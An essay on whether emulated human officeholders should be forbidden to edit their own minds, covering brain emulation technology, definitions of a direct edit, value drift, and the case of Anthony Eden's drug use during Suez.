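# Forbidding emulated officeholders from editing their own minds while holding power

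## Emulated people in office and the rule under discussion

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one or is close to doing so. If engineers ever succeed, an emulated person's values, memories and motives will be stored as data, and anyone with the right access, including the emulated person herself, could rewrite them. That becomes a public matter once she is a minister, a judge, a military commander or a regulator. One possible safeguard is a rule that forbids emulated people from editing their own minds while they hold power.

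### How a brain would become a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the procedure that later writers follow. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them in enough detail to show the synapses, the points where nerve cells connect. Software traces the cells from slice to slice and estimates the numbers needed to model each cell and connection. A computer then runs the model, joined to a simulated body. Slicing destroys the brain, so the biological person is no longer alive when the emulation starts. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this destructive uploading and says many believe it may be the first form of uploading to become feasible.

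Suppose x(t) is the complete state of a brain at time t, and I is its sensory input. A rule f determines the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g determines its behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation of the brain only has to match the behaviour O, whereas an emulation also has to run on the same f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

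Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. They do not expect an exact match, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences would grow and the emulation would soon diverge from its original.

They also argue that an engineer could run an emulation without understanding it. She would need to know the low-level parts and the local rules by which they change, but not why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. By the same reasoning, an early emulated person might have access to every number in her own mind and very little idea which of them make up a fear.

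Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements in brain emulation, from an inventory of brain parts up to a program that could do every task of a job normally held by a human. That level is enough for holding office, and they think reaching it requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. They treat consciousness and personal identity as further questions. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would probably be conscious, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original. Whether an emulated official could misuse power doesn't depend on either question, though whether she is conscious affects how much a restriction on her mind would harm her.

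### What changes when a mind is software

A snapshot is a file that records an emulation's complete state at one moment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates the synaptic state of a human brain at 3 to 5 petabytes (3 to 5 million gigabytes), which is large but ordinary for a data centre. The memo was written with help from an AI model and describes its appendix estimates as rough, so its figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

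Snapshots allow things that are impossible for a biological person. Operators could stop the program and restart it a year later, and the person would have experienced nothing in between. They could load one snapshot on two machines, creating two people who share a past but diverge from then on. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects such copying to be cheap. Operators could also restore a person to an earlier state. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, describes someone who saves herself at a moment of peak productivity and reboots from disk when she later feels differently. She adds that a "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep other people's goals where he wants them.

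Sources disagree about how fast emulated people might think. Salamon imagines a hundred or a thousand times human speed, given sufficient hardware. The memo estimates about five times. A brain model has to update every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all its processors have to finish one update before any of them starts the next. At five times human speed, each update has to finish in 20 microseconds, and the calculations for the cells alone take about 11. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. The estimate assumes processors and network links like today's, so it is a better guide to the first emulations than to later ones.

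The rule addresses a further consequence, which is that someone can write to the file. Ordinary experience reaches a mind through I and changes x by way of f. A direct edit overwrites part of x, or alters f, without passing through the person's own perception and thought. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can cleanly improve one piece of it. She still expects people to try variations and copy whichever version works, and she warns that once the editing starts, brains can "become inhuman fast". That is the worry behind the rule, though she mentions it only in passing in a short talk and offers no evidence for it.

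### Where the technology stands in late 2026

No one has mapped a whole human brain down to its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece imaged in that detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, of which reviewers had fully checked 104. Images of an entire human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes.

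Computer models with as many neurons as a human brain exist. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one in which a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team took the wiring probabilities from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres. The model was a test of computing capacity and is far too coarse to hold anyone's memories.

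The real progress has been with the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers finished a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley turned it into a running model, with Philip Shiu as first author of the paper. Zanichelli and colleagues credit that model with 91% accuracy across 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined a model of this kind to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The simulated fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, researchers had measured which cells connect and at how many points. Modellers filled in the rest, partly with another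 model's predictions and partly with single values applied to every neuron alike. Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the new part that links brain to body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

That missing part matters because lifelike movement is weak evidence. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, wired a worm's connectome (its map of neural connections) to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, but the team calls it biologically meaningless. The maps are still improving. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system.

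A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and size may not be the hardest problem. Most current brain models hold the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot learn. The memo estimates that such an emulation would be useful for only seconds or minutes, which is too short to hold any job. An emulation that can learn needs accurate learning rules, and small errors in them might affect a person like years on a drug, leaving her recognisable but with a different temperament. An emulated official could then undergo value drift, a gradual change in what she cares about, even if nobody had edited her.

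Forecasts for a human emulation cluster around "a few decades". Schons gives that estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, as does the Allen Institute in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The two estimates are hardly independent, since Schons led a 2025 report that an Allen Institute scientist helped write. The short summary of that report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons may arrive within the decade, and that a coalition on the scale of CERN could take on a human project "in about a decade or more". An older essay, Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, allowed that human emulation could take centuries.

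### Why emulated people might hold power

Some writers on AI safety would like emulated people to exist before very capable AI does. Salamon argues that most goals a powerful AI might have would be fatal to us and that designing one with acceptable goals leaves little room for error, whereas an emulated person is more familiar and starts out with human values. If the leading country or company in a race is four years ahead and can run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, it has four thousand years of working time to make the next step safe. Its managers could also test a person in a role, restart her from the same snapshot and test her again, which would make her conduct far more predictable than an ordinary colleague's. Salamon herself calls that picture rather dystopian.

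She does not think a world with emulations would stay as it is, because emulated researchers could build AI faster than biological ones. Their value would be in supervising the move to AI. A related hope is to copy a few trusted people many times and let the copies oversee AI systems through a dangerous period. Both plans deliberately put emulated people in charge of something important.

Emulated people might also gain power without anyone planning it. Scientific American's essayist points out that speed and copying together could turn one uploaded person into a vast population of fast thinkers. Shulman argues that groups of related copies, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, could override human values but could also solve global coordination problems that no one else can. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human who combines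 the benefit and the danger, being more or less an AI with human values but also cut off from humanity and very powerful "through fast, self-modified cognition". Self-modification is part of that danger, and a promise of good values at the start does little to reduce it.

Many people doubt that emulation can arrive in time for any of this. Salamon was least certain about this point, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even with its help, a human emulation would take roughly another year or more. The first emulations would each need about 20,000 high-end processors, at some $40,000 an hour. At that price, running one continuously at human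 speed for a four-year term of office would cost about $1.4 billion. The paper also questions whether emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI systems, which engineers can inspect and test more thoroughly. Schons came to the field because of AI risk and now says he is less certain that emulation would help, given the speed of AI development.

The argument from timing looks strong, and it probably rules out emulated overseers in any realistic plan for the next decade. It bears less on whether to adopt the rule, because a society that gets emulated people late, after advanced AI, will still have to decide whether they may govern and on what terms. The memo sets that longer-term role aside without arguing against it.

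### The rule, and a minister who wants an exception

Under the rule, an emulated person who holds public power may not directly edit her own mind, or have someone else do it, until she leaves office. She may still change as other people do, through experience, learning, argument and ageing.

No one appears to have published a fully worked-out version of this rule. Emulation studies, philosophy, law and psychiatry each contain parts of it, but combining them requires inference.

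Suppose a country appoints an emulated minister. A committee reads her record, questions her at length and approves her for four years, and the state keeps a snapshot of her from the day she takes office. Some months later she decides that her fear of conflict is hurting her work. She puts off confronting officials who mislead her, and in negotiations she gives up points she could have held. A therapist might help her over a year or two, but an engineer who knew which parts of her stored state sustain the fear could remove it that night. She asks for the edit. She is sincere, and she may be right that she would govern better. But the committee may have approved her partly because she seemed careful and slow to escalate, and that fear may have made her so.

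Her request raises most of the questions that the rule has to meet:

- Does deleting a fear differ in kind from losing it in therapy? Would restoring an old snapshot count as an edit, or running at double speed?
- Biological ministers take medication and change their minds in office. What would justify a stricter standard for her?
- If she agreed to the ban when she was appointed, does that agreement still bind her once she sincerely rejects it?
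- Could she have the edit and withdraw from the decisions it affects, or should she have to resign first?
- Who, if anyone, may grant an exception, and what if the minister's own government controls that body?
- How could outsiders tell that she had kept to the rule without reading her entire mind?
- Would the rule survive if rival governments let their own ministers improve themselves?

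## What counts as editing one's own mind

An emulated minister who wants to lose her fear of conflict could see a therapist for a year or have an engineer remove the fear overnight. A court enforcing the ban would need to explain why only the engineer's work counts as an edit. It could not define an edit as any change to her brain, because therapy changes her brain too. A law against changing brains would even forbid conversation, since speaking to someone alters the signals in their nerve cells, as *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* points out.

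Lawyers and philosophers have faced a similar problem with drugs and brain stimulation. Most of them were working on a right against interference by others, so their definitions need some adjustment to fit a rule about what officeholders do to themselves. A usable definition must address how a change reaches the mind, what it alters, who causes it, and whether its reversibility matters.

### How the change reaches the mind

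*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* includes a definition by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who classify interventions by their route to the brain. Indirect interventions reach a person through her senses, and her psychological mechanisms process them before they have any effect. Direct interventions are "stimuli reaching the brain by other routes than sensual perception", such as drugs and brain stimulation. The route matters because it affects how much control she has. She can question an argument she hears and decide how much of it to accept, but she has less opportunity to do that with a subliminal image, and little or none with an electric current.

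Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, draw a similar distinction mathematically. They treat an agent's policy π as a function from its whole history to its next action. A program that learns chess will play differently after a thousand games, but its policy has not changed, because the same function already determined how it would play after any given thousand games. To model self-modification, they give every action two parts, which can be written as a(t) = (w(t), π(t+1)), where w(t) is what the agent does in the world and π(t+1) is the policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that always chooses π(t+1) = π(t) does not modify itself, however much it learns.

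Therapy is learning in this sense, whereas the engineer would bypass the minister's own perception and thought. Both might leave her about equally afraid, so they differ more in process than in result. The process matters for someone in office because a year of therapy would give her many chances to stop, and her colleagues would see her changing and could object.

Hunger, tiredness and ageing ordinarily change a mind, as perception and thought do. An emulation with a realistic simulated body might grow hungry, tired and old as its update rule f runs in the usual way. A court would therefore have to ask whether someone wrote a change in or whether it came about as the emulation ran by its existing rules on whatever she experienced.

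Several philosophers doubt that it matters so much whether an influence is direct or indirect. Neil Levy argues that indirect influences often bypass a person's judgement too, and that in general they cause far more harm and injustice than direct ones. Jesper Ryberg accepts that people can sometimes control indirect influences but thinks that quite often they can't. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds*, proposes testing instead whether a change works through processes insensitive to the reasons bearing on it. This test covers brain stimulation and can also cover subliminal imagery and conditioning, such as by the loot boxes (randomised rewards) in computer games.

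There is also a legal objection to requiring directness. European courts already accept that threats and defamation can violate a person's mental integrity, and legal writers treat brainwashing and re-education camps as standard violations of freedom of thought. All of these affect the mind indirectly, through the senses. For this reason, *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* argues that an interference need not be direct to infringe the right, though it accepts that directness may affect whether the interference is justifiable.

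These objections are weaker against the ban than against a human right to mental integrity. Such a right should cover every serious way others can damage a mind. The ban restricts what an officeholder does to herself, and if it covered all indirect influence, a minister would be liable for changing her mind after hearing a good argument. Directness is therefore a reasonable main test for the ban, even if it is a poor test of what harms people.

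It does leave a loophole, which Douglas's test helps to close. An emulated minister may spend her working life in a simulated office. Designers could try a thousand versions of that office on copies of her and keep the one that most reliably produced the opinions they wanted. Everything would reach her through her eyes and ears, but she might have no more control over the outcome than over the effects of a drug.

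### What the change alters

In *Eine kleine Ergänzung aus der Sicht des Rechts* ("A small addition from the point of view of law"), a talk for the German Ethics Council, Merkel (2018) sorts enhancements by target and by means. The targets are cognitive abilities, emotional states and motivational states. The means are drugs, genetic changes, electromagnetic stimulation, surgery and optogenetics, which uses light to control nerve cells.

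Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that an upload could mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering by altering its simulated neurons. For an emulated person, all of these would be edits to the same file. Current law can treat a cup of coffee and a brain operation differently partly because they involve different objects and professions. A law for emulations would have to distinguish them by their effects.

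*Saving Machines From Themselves* (Suber 2002), an essay on machines that can rewrite their own code, suggests a scale of edits from shallow to deep. Caffeine is shallow because it gives a brief, mild boost and leaves the structure of the mind alone. Permanently blocking access to certain memories would be deep, and so would gaining the power to believe whatever one wishes. As Bublitz and Merkel observe, biological people can't change their beliefs just by wanting to, or even concentrate whenever they like.

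Suber adds that depth and precision vary independently. Changing a single number could have a profound effect if that number governs how strongly every cell responds to some signal, so the size of an edit in bytes is a poor measure of its importance.

A law also needs a lower limit, or it would punish edits that make no difference. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), who defend a legal right to mental integrity, compare it with the law on unwanted touching, which disregards trivial cases. In their example, waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver does not infringe her bodily integrity. They leave open how large a mental effect must be before it counts, so a statute on officeholders would have to use examples to show where the limit lies.

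### Who causes it, and whether anyone can undo it

The neuroethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno count an action as a threat to mental integrity only if it involves direct access to neural signalling, lacks the person's informed consent and causes harm. The minister's edit would fail the last two conditions, since she asks for it and it may do her good, so a ban on self-editing has to drop them. Suber's comparison with pilots shows why that can be reasonable. The law forbids pilots to drink on duty in order to protect the passengers, so a pilot's consent to being drunk is irrelevant.

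The ban needs a test of responsibility instead of a test of consent. An officeholder should answer for any edit that she makes, requests or knowingly allows. She should also answer for edits she arranged earlier, for instance if, before her appointment, she set up a program to rewrite her in the third month. If an enemy edits her without her knowledge, she has broken no rule, but the change is still a direct edit, and the public would have good reason to ask whether she can stay in office.

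Operators can use a snapshot to reverse any edit, but both ways of doing so have problems. Restoring the minister's complete state from before the edit would erase everything she had learned since. Restoring only the parameters that the engineer changed would leave her with the habits and memories she formed while the edit was in place.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried a version of the partial method on an AI agent made up of a small language model, a written self-description and a memory. The original description called for careful reasoning, and an edited one called for quick, decisive answers. The agent worked under the edited description for a while and stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. The agent's score for the decisive style was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 under the edited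 description, and 5.4 after the original was restored. About two-thirds of the shift therefore survived ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

This preliminary experiment used one family of models and five tasks, and another language model did the scoring. We can't use it to estimate what share of an edit would survive in a human brain, but the same mechanism should apply there. A minister who spends six months in office without fear will remember the confrontations she won, and restoring her fear would not remove those memories.

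Tallam also offers a rough score for how hard each part of a self-modifying system is to govern, g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε). Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, o is how easily outsiders can observe it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Using values that Tallam says are guesses, the agent's readable self-description scores 0.02 and its numerical weights score 0.90. An emulated brain would consist almost entirely of material like the weights.

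A further obstacle, according to Sotala, is that someone who edits her own motives may no longer want to change back. An upload distressed by the deaths of friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive, and would then see nothing to repair. The ban should therefore still cover reversible edits, though reversibility is a reason to treat them as less serious.

### A definition and some hard cases

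These answers can be combined into a definition. The wording is an inference from this literature and comes from no existing law or proposal:

A *direct edit* is a change that a person or program makes to an emulated person's stored state, or to the rules and parameters that govern how that state develops. Changes that arise from her own perception and thought, or from the ordinary running of the emulation, are not direct edits. An officeholder breaks the ban if she makes a direct edit to herself, asks for one, knowingly allows one or arranges one in advance, unless its effect on her mind is trivial. She also breaks it if she knowingly enters an environment that someone has tuned to change her values or motives by means that do not respond to reasons. Both rules apply even if she could reverse the change.

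The table applies this definition to cases in which the answer isn't obvious.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated caffeine | Direct edit, but allowed | It acts on her cells without passing through perception. In an ordinary dose the effect is mild and soon gone. |
| Simulated antidepressant | Banned unless she obtains an exception | It takes the same route as caffeine, but its purpose is to change mood and motivation for months. |
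| Deleting a traumatic memory | Banned | It overwrites her stored state, and the memory may be one source of her caution. |
| Software bug fix | Depends on what it changes | A repair to the host computer that leaves her sequence of mental states the same does not edit her. A repair to the rule by which she learns does. |
| Faster clock | Not a direct edit, but needs its own limit | She passes through states by the same rule as before, only sooner. |
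| Meditation | Allowed | It may change her deeply, but it works through her own attention and practice. |
| Choosing an environment designed to change her views | Usually allowed | A course of study or a stay abroad gives her reasons and experiences. An environment tuned to condition her falls under the ban. |
| Asking a subordinate to make the edit | Banned | She caused it, and the subordinate's hand on the keyboard makes no difference. |
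| Making an edited copy that takes over the office | Banned unless the copy wins a fresh appointment | Nobody has edited her, but an edited mind now holds the power. |
| Restoring an old snapshot of herself | Banned | It erases whatever she has learned since the snapshot. |

Simulated caffeine shows why the definition has to include triviality. Its effect could be produced in at least two ways: software could model a drink passing through a simulated gut and bloodstream, or an engineer could adjust the affected receptors in the simulated cells. The second method looks more like tampering, but if the effect is the same, a law that allowed only the first would be based on a superficial difference.

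It is hard to tell whether a bug fix will change how an emulation behaves. Everitt and colleagues remark that some self-modifications may be harmless or useful, such as one that saves computing time while leaving behaviour essentially identical, but that it may be hard to permit only those. An emulation's behaviour would also have to stay essentially identical for years. Correcting an error in a learning rule can change a person's temperament, just as the error did. By the time engineers find the error, it may have partly shaped the person whom the committee approved.

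Changing an emulation's clock speed does not count as an edit under the equation x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), because doubling the speed halves the time each step takes and leaves f unchanged. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulated people, accordingly expects them to change speed by changing hardware. The political effects could still be large. Sotala calculates that even a 10% advantage in speed gives a mind more than an extra month every year. A minister at double speed would live through eight years during a four-year term, with twice as much time for ordinary value drift as the committee had in mind. A limit on speed would deal with this better than broadening the definition of "edit" to include changes in clock speed.

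Meditation is awkward for Douglas's test because someone who grows calmer after months of practice has not necessarily been given any reason to be calm. The test of route handles it easily because the change passes through the person's own experience. The ban permits education and habituation for the same reason, however deep their effects go, so it can leave open whether they are shallow or deep. Suber doesn't decide that question either, though he notes that they can entrench ways of thinking that no later education will remove.

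If the ban applied only to a particular running program, the minister could evade it by copying herself, having an engineer remove the copy's fear, and then stepping aside in its favour. She could truthfully say that she had never edited herself. Shanahan (2011), writing about AI systems that design better ones, uses "successor" for both a separate creation and the result of self-modification. The law should likewise cover both by attaching the ban to the office, so that whoever exercises the minister's powers must have the mind that the committee approved, changed only in permitted ways.

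The same reasoning applies to restoring an unedited snapshot. An employer might welcome Salamon's idea of rebooting a person from a moment of peak productivity, but a minister who rebooted this way every evening would forget each day's warnings and promises and could not answer questions about them.

### Why a ban on editing values may fail

The committee cared about the minister's character, but a law that forbade only edits to her values, and let her improve her memory or arithmetic as she likes, would be hard to apply because a brain doesn't store values separately. An emulation's data would describe cells, connections and the strengths of those connections, and the same connections may serve a skill, a memory and a preference.

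It isn't clear what a court should look for. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum post, observes that a value is not the same as a feeling of liking, though the two go together. Nor can we define a person's values as whatever she is optimising for, because parts of a person work against each other. During insomnia, for example, some of her neurons keep her awake when she wants to sleep.

Everitt and colleagues describe one model in which an agent edits its policy and another in which it edits its utility function u, which scores outcomes and so represents its goals. They show that, in the standard setting without self-modification, any policy π is the best policy for some utility function, such as one that gives full marks when the latest action is the one π would choose and zero otherwise. An agent can therefore produce any change in its behaviour by changing its goals. The converse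 is a problem for a narrow ban on editing values, because an engineer who could freely edit how the minister tends to act could make her behave as though she had different values without touching anything labelled as a value. Real people have no tidy utility function, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that her conduct alone would not reveal which kind of edit she had.

Edits could also change values by accident. A minister with perfect recall might become less forgiving because every slight stays vivid. Suber describes how such effects could form a chain. A machine edits itself to satisfy desire A and acquires desire B as a side effect, then edits itself to satisfy B and acquires C. He imagines a machine that sets out to become more considerate, agrees to every step, and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends.

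People who debate emulation and AI safety online have turned this worry into a general argument. No theory specifies what a person's preferences are, so engineers can't deliberately hold them constant, and their rules of thumb are likely to fail when a mind moves into unfamiliar territory. They must therefore either leave intelligence almost unchanged or accept an unmeasured shift in preferences. A person whose preferences have shifted has no reason, by her new preferences, to shift them back. Further shifts add to the first, and she can end up with preferences far from her original ones even if no single step looked alarming.

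*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a later forum survey, likewise rates the potential for value drift much higher in brain emulation than in other routes to greater intelligence. It adds that thinking depends on processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and that nobody knows much about these processes.

One participant in the original debate replied that human preferences have always changed, that a large benefit may justify a little drift, and that the argument includes no estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. A more practical reply is that small, well-understood edits may be safe. Hanson expects emulated people to have few other edits available, because he thinks brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Sotala suggests that a digital mind could test each change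 at length on many copies of itself before adopting it.

This second reply seems right for small gains in ability. People drink coffee and remain recognisably themselves, so not every gain in ability brings an important change in values. The forum argument is much stronger against large increases in intelligence, where we have no comparable experience to rely on.

But it is hard to establish in advance that an edit is "small" and "well-understood". Changing one number may have deep effects. Suber thinks a machine could probably work out how to lengthen its attention span, but that learning languages faster or telling funnier jokes would take a great deal of trial and error. Sotala concedes that a modification could have unseen long-term problems. If early emulations run at about five times human speed, as one estimate suggests, a copy would need almost ten months to live through the equivalent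 of a four-year term. Someone would then still need a test that could detect a change in its values. Sotala's method also raises an ethical problem, because it involves deleting the copies that turn out badly.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that raising introspection along with intelligence might limit the drift, because the person would understand herself better as she changed. This is plausible, though nobody can test it yet. Even if she sees clearly that she has become more ruthless, she may approve of the change, because she will judge it by her new standards.

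### A narrow ban and a broad one

A narrow version of the rule would forbid direct edits to values, memory and motivation but let the officeholder edit her abilities. A broad version would forbid every direct edit except those on a published list, which might include ordinary doses of simulated caffeine and repairs to the host computer that don't change her mental states.

The minister's request shows how easily someone could get around the narrow version. Merkel treats emotion as a category separate from both ability and motivation, so the minister's lawyers could argue that the ban does not mention fear. If the court disagreed, she could instead ask for faster recall of her briefing papers under stress, or for steadier attention when someone shouts at her. Both sound like abilities, but together they might remove most of the fear's effect on her conduct, including the slowness to escalate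 that the committee may have valued. This could happen even if she were honest, because she might want only the better recall and find afterwards that confrontation no longer troubled her.

The broad ban would forbid the edit unless someone with authority granted an exception, because the engineer would be writing to her stored state and the edit isn't on the list. Neither the label nor her sincerity would matter, and a court could decide the case without a theory of what values are.

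The broad ban has drawbacks that the narrow one avoids. It would stop her from making edits that affect only ability, and she might govern worse without them. It would also forbid repairing memories corrupted by a hardware fault, which looks more like treatment than enhancement and which a sensible system would have some way to permit. People would also try to pass off larger changes as items on the list of exceptions, so the rule would have to specify, for example, how much caffeine counts as an "ordinary dose".

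It would also miss some things. The minister could enter a simulation in which officials confront her again and again and each confrontation ends well. At five times human speed, a weekend would give her ten days of practice. She would be learning from experience, much as patients do when therapists expose them to what they fear. But exposure works at least partly by conditioning, and if the simulation's designers had tuned it on copies of her, it would start to resemble the tailored office that the definition forbids. Courts could reasonably disagree about when such practice becomes forbidden. Neither version of the ban would address changes that come from time in office, such as growing used to deference.

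On balance, the broad ban looks better for the first emulated officeholders, mainly because nobody can yet show that an edit to ability leaves values alone. Until someone can, courts applying the narrow ban would have to enforce a boundary that engineers can't find. If neuroscientists could one day trace a person's caution to particular parts of her stored state, and predict what else changing those parts would affect, the broad ban's list of permitted edits could grow until the two bans were nearly the same.

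## The case for a ban during a term of office

A broad ban on direct edits could leave an officeholder with a fear or a bias that an engineer could have removed in an evening. The argument for making her put up with that has four steps:

- People gave her power because they knew something about her dispositions.
- A direct edit can change those dispositions quickly, and nobody else need notice.
- Holding power gives her motives for edits that would harm other people, such as removing guilt or doubt.
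- The law should therefore bar direct edits until she gives up the power.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim about trust fits some offices better than others. A committee that questions a judge for days is choosing her for her temperament as well as her knowledge of the law. Voters in a party system may know little about a candidate beyond her party, and many would have voted for anyone it nominated. Dispositions also matter less where rules leave an official almost no discretion, so applying the ban to an emulated clerk who issues parking permits would achieve little.

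Even people who care mainly about a candidate's programme rely on her record to judge whether she will carry it out. Ten years of patience under provocation is good evidence of how she will behave next year, but much weaker evidence if an engineer has since changed whatever made her patient.

An edit can be quick almost by definition, but whether it can be kept secret is less certain. It happens inside a data centre and leaves no visible mark, and an edited minister could keep up her old manner in public while deciding differently in private. Early engineers might not be skilled enough to manage this, though. If they can't tell which parts of a brain sustain a fear, their edits will be crude, and colleagues may well notice that something is wrong. That is little comfort, because crude edits would also make accidents more likely.

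The claim about motives has the least support, because nobody has ever been able to make such an edit and we can only guess from the nature of the work. A commander may lie awake over the people an attack killed, and a minister may have to defend a policy she doubts. Removing the guilt or doubt might make them feel better and even make their jobs easier, but it could harm people whom the guilt or doubt had protected. The minister's party might also prefer someone who couldn't waver, and press her to make the edit.

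Many officials would presumably want edits that made them kinder or more honest. The case for a ban is consistent with this, but it assumes that harmful motives are reasonably common and that outsiders have trouble telling harmful requests from good ones.

Even if these arguments are right, the law could require an officeholder to announce each edit, or to seek reappointment after it, instead of banning edits. An announcement would tell the public that she had changed something, but nobody could yet say with much confidence what else had changed with it. She would judge the result by her edited standards, and she might control the officials responsible for checking it. Reappointment deals with these problems better, and it is close to what the ban already allows, since she may leave office, have the edit and stand again. The case for a ban over disclosure alone therefore depends heavily on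 how little anyone can predict about the effects of edits, and it would weaken as neuroscience improved.

### Anthony Eden and the purple hearts

Biological politicians have already governed on drugs that act directly on the brain. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis, is a much-disputed case. He sent troops to Egypt in 1956 after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Eden had secretly agreed a plan with France under which Israel would invade Egypt, giving British and French forces an excuse to seize the canal. American financial pressure forced him to accept a ceasefire within days, and he resigned the following January.

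Eden had been ill since 1953, when a surgeon cut his bile duct during a gall bladder operation. Years of infection and pain followed. Stone-Lee (2006), in *Eden*, reports that the prime minister's diaries suggest he consulted doctors at least ten times between the nationalisation in late July and the end of October, while he was making his secret plans. His biographer D. R. Thorpe says that he took more and more drugs for the pain, and amphetamines and barbiturates to counter their side effects.

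For decades the exact drugs were only rumoured. In 2006 David Owen, a former foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, obtained a paper by Eden's physician. *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* (Morris, 2006) reports that the paper confirmed Eden had been prescribed Drinamyl, a mixture of amphetamine and barbiturate known in Britain as "purple hearts". The pharmacologist Malcolm Lader told the newspaper that people on Drinamyl lose their inhibitions and act out of character, and that larger doses can make them paranoid. Owen added that patients on such drugs very often raise the dose without telling their doctors. He concluded that a healthy Eden would not have contemplated the invasion.

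Robert Carr, Eden's former parliamentary private secretary, also found it hard to accept that Eden's health had no decisive influence, at least on how he conducted the policy. Anthony Nutting, a minister who resigned over Suez, remembered Eden shouting down the telephone that he wanted Nasser destroyed.

Others who knew Eden or studied him disagree. Sir Peter Tapsell, his personal assistant in the 1955 election, told Stone-Lee that Eden looked completely calm during appalling scenes in the House of Commons, and that his mistake was a tactical one, colluding with Israel. But Tapsell had no personal contact with Eden during the crisis. According to Prospect's *The shadows of Suez*, Thorpe, who had access to the medical records, gives strong evidence that Eden stayed calm and did not depend on drugs. The Conservative peer Lord Lexden wrote in The House Magazine (2016) that the records disprove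 the widespread belief that Suez made Eden dependent on Benzedrine, an amphetamine. Lexden's *In defence of Anthony Eden* (2022) cites Thorpe for the view that Eden directed policy firmly in late 1956.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Eden could have been prescribed Drinamyl without being dependent on Benzedrine or any other drug. A drug could also have affected his judgement without dependence, since an ordinary dose can make someone bolder than usual even if they never crave it. His calm in the Commons is some evidence that he was not visibly disturbed, but it is weaker evidence of how he weighed the risks in private, particularly as one of Drinamyl's two ingredients was a sedative.

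Suez also has good explanations that don't involve drugs. Carlton, in *Leadership and Change*, endorses a newspaper's verdict that Eden, unlike any of his successors, still thought of Britain as a great power, and that Suez was the first crisis to prove him wrong. Many healthy men made the same mistake. The Spectator (1958) had already objected that putting all the blame on Eden's illness was ridiculous, because his fellow ministers were collectively responsible for the venture.

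Discover's *John F. Kennedy, speed freak?* summarises a similar suggestion by Owen about Kennedy, who took stimulants and steroids as president. Kennedy performed badly over the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and at a summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He later cut back on the drugs and handled the Cuban missile crisis very well. As the article points out, a sceptic would say that he had simply learned from his mistakes. This is one of the few cases where a leader's conduct clearly improved, and we can't tell whether the cause was a chemical change or ordinary experience.

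It seems fairly safe to conclude that Eden took a mind-altering drug while planning a war, and that the public didn't know. We don't know whether the drug changed his decision, and we may never know. His case is therefore good evidence for the claim about secrecy but only weak evidence for the claim about harm. It also counts against a very strict rule, because Eden took the drugs to treat an injury, and a ban would have forced him to choose between resigning and governing in more pain. Owen himself called for openness about leaders' health, which is much milder than a ban.

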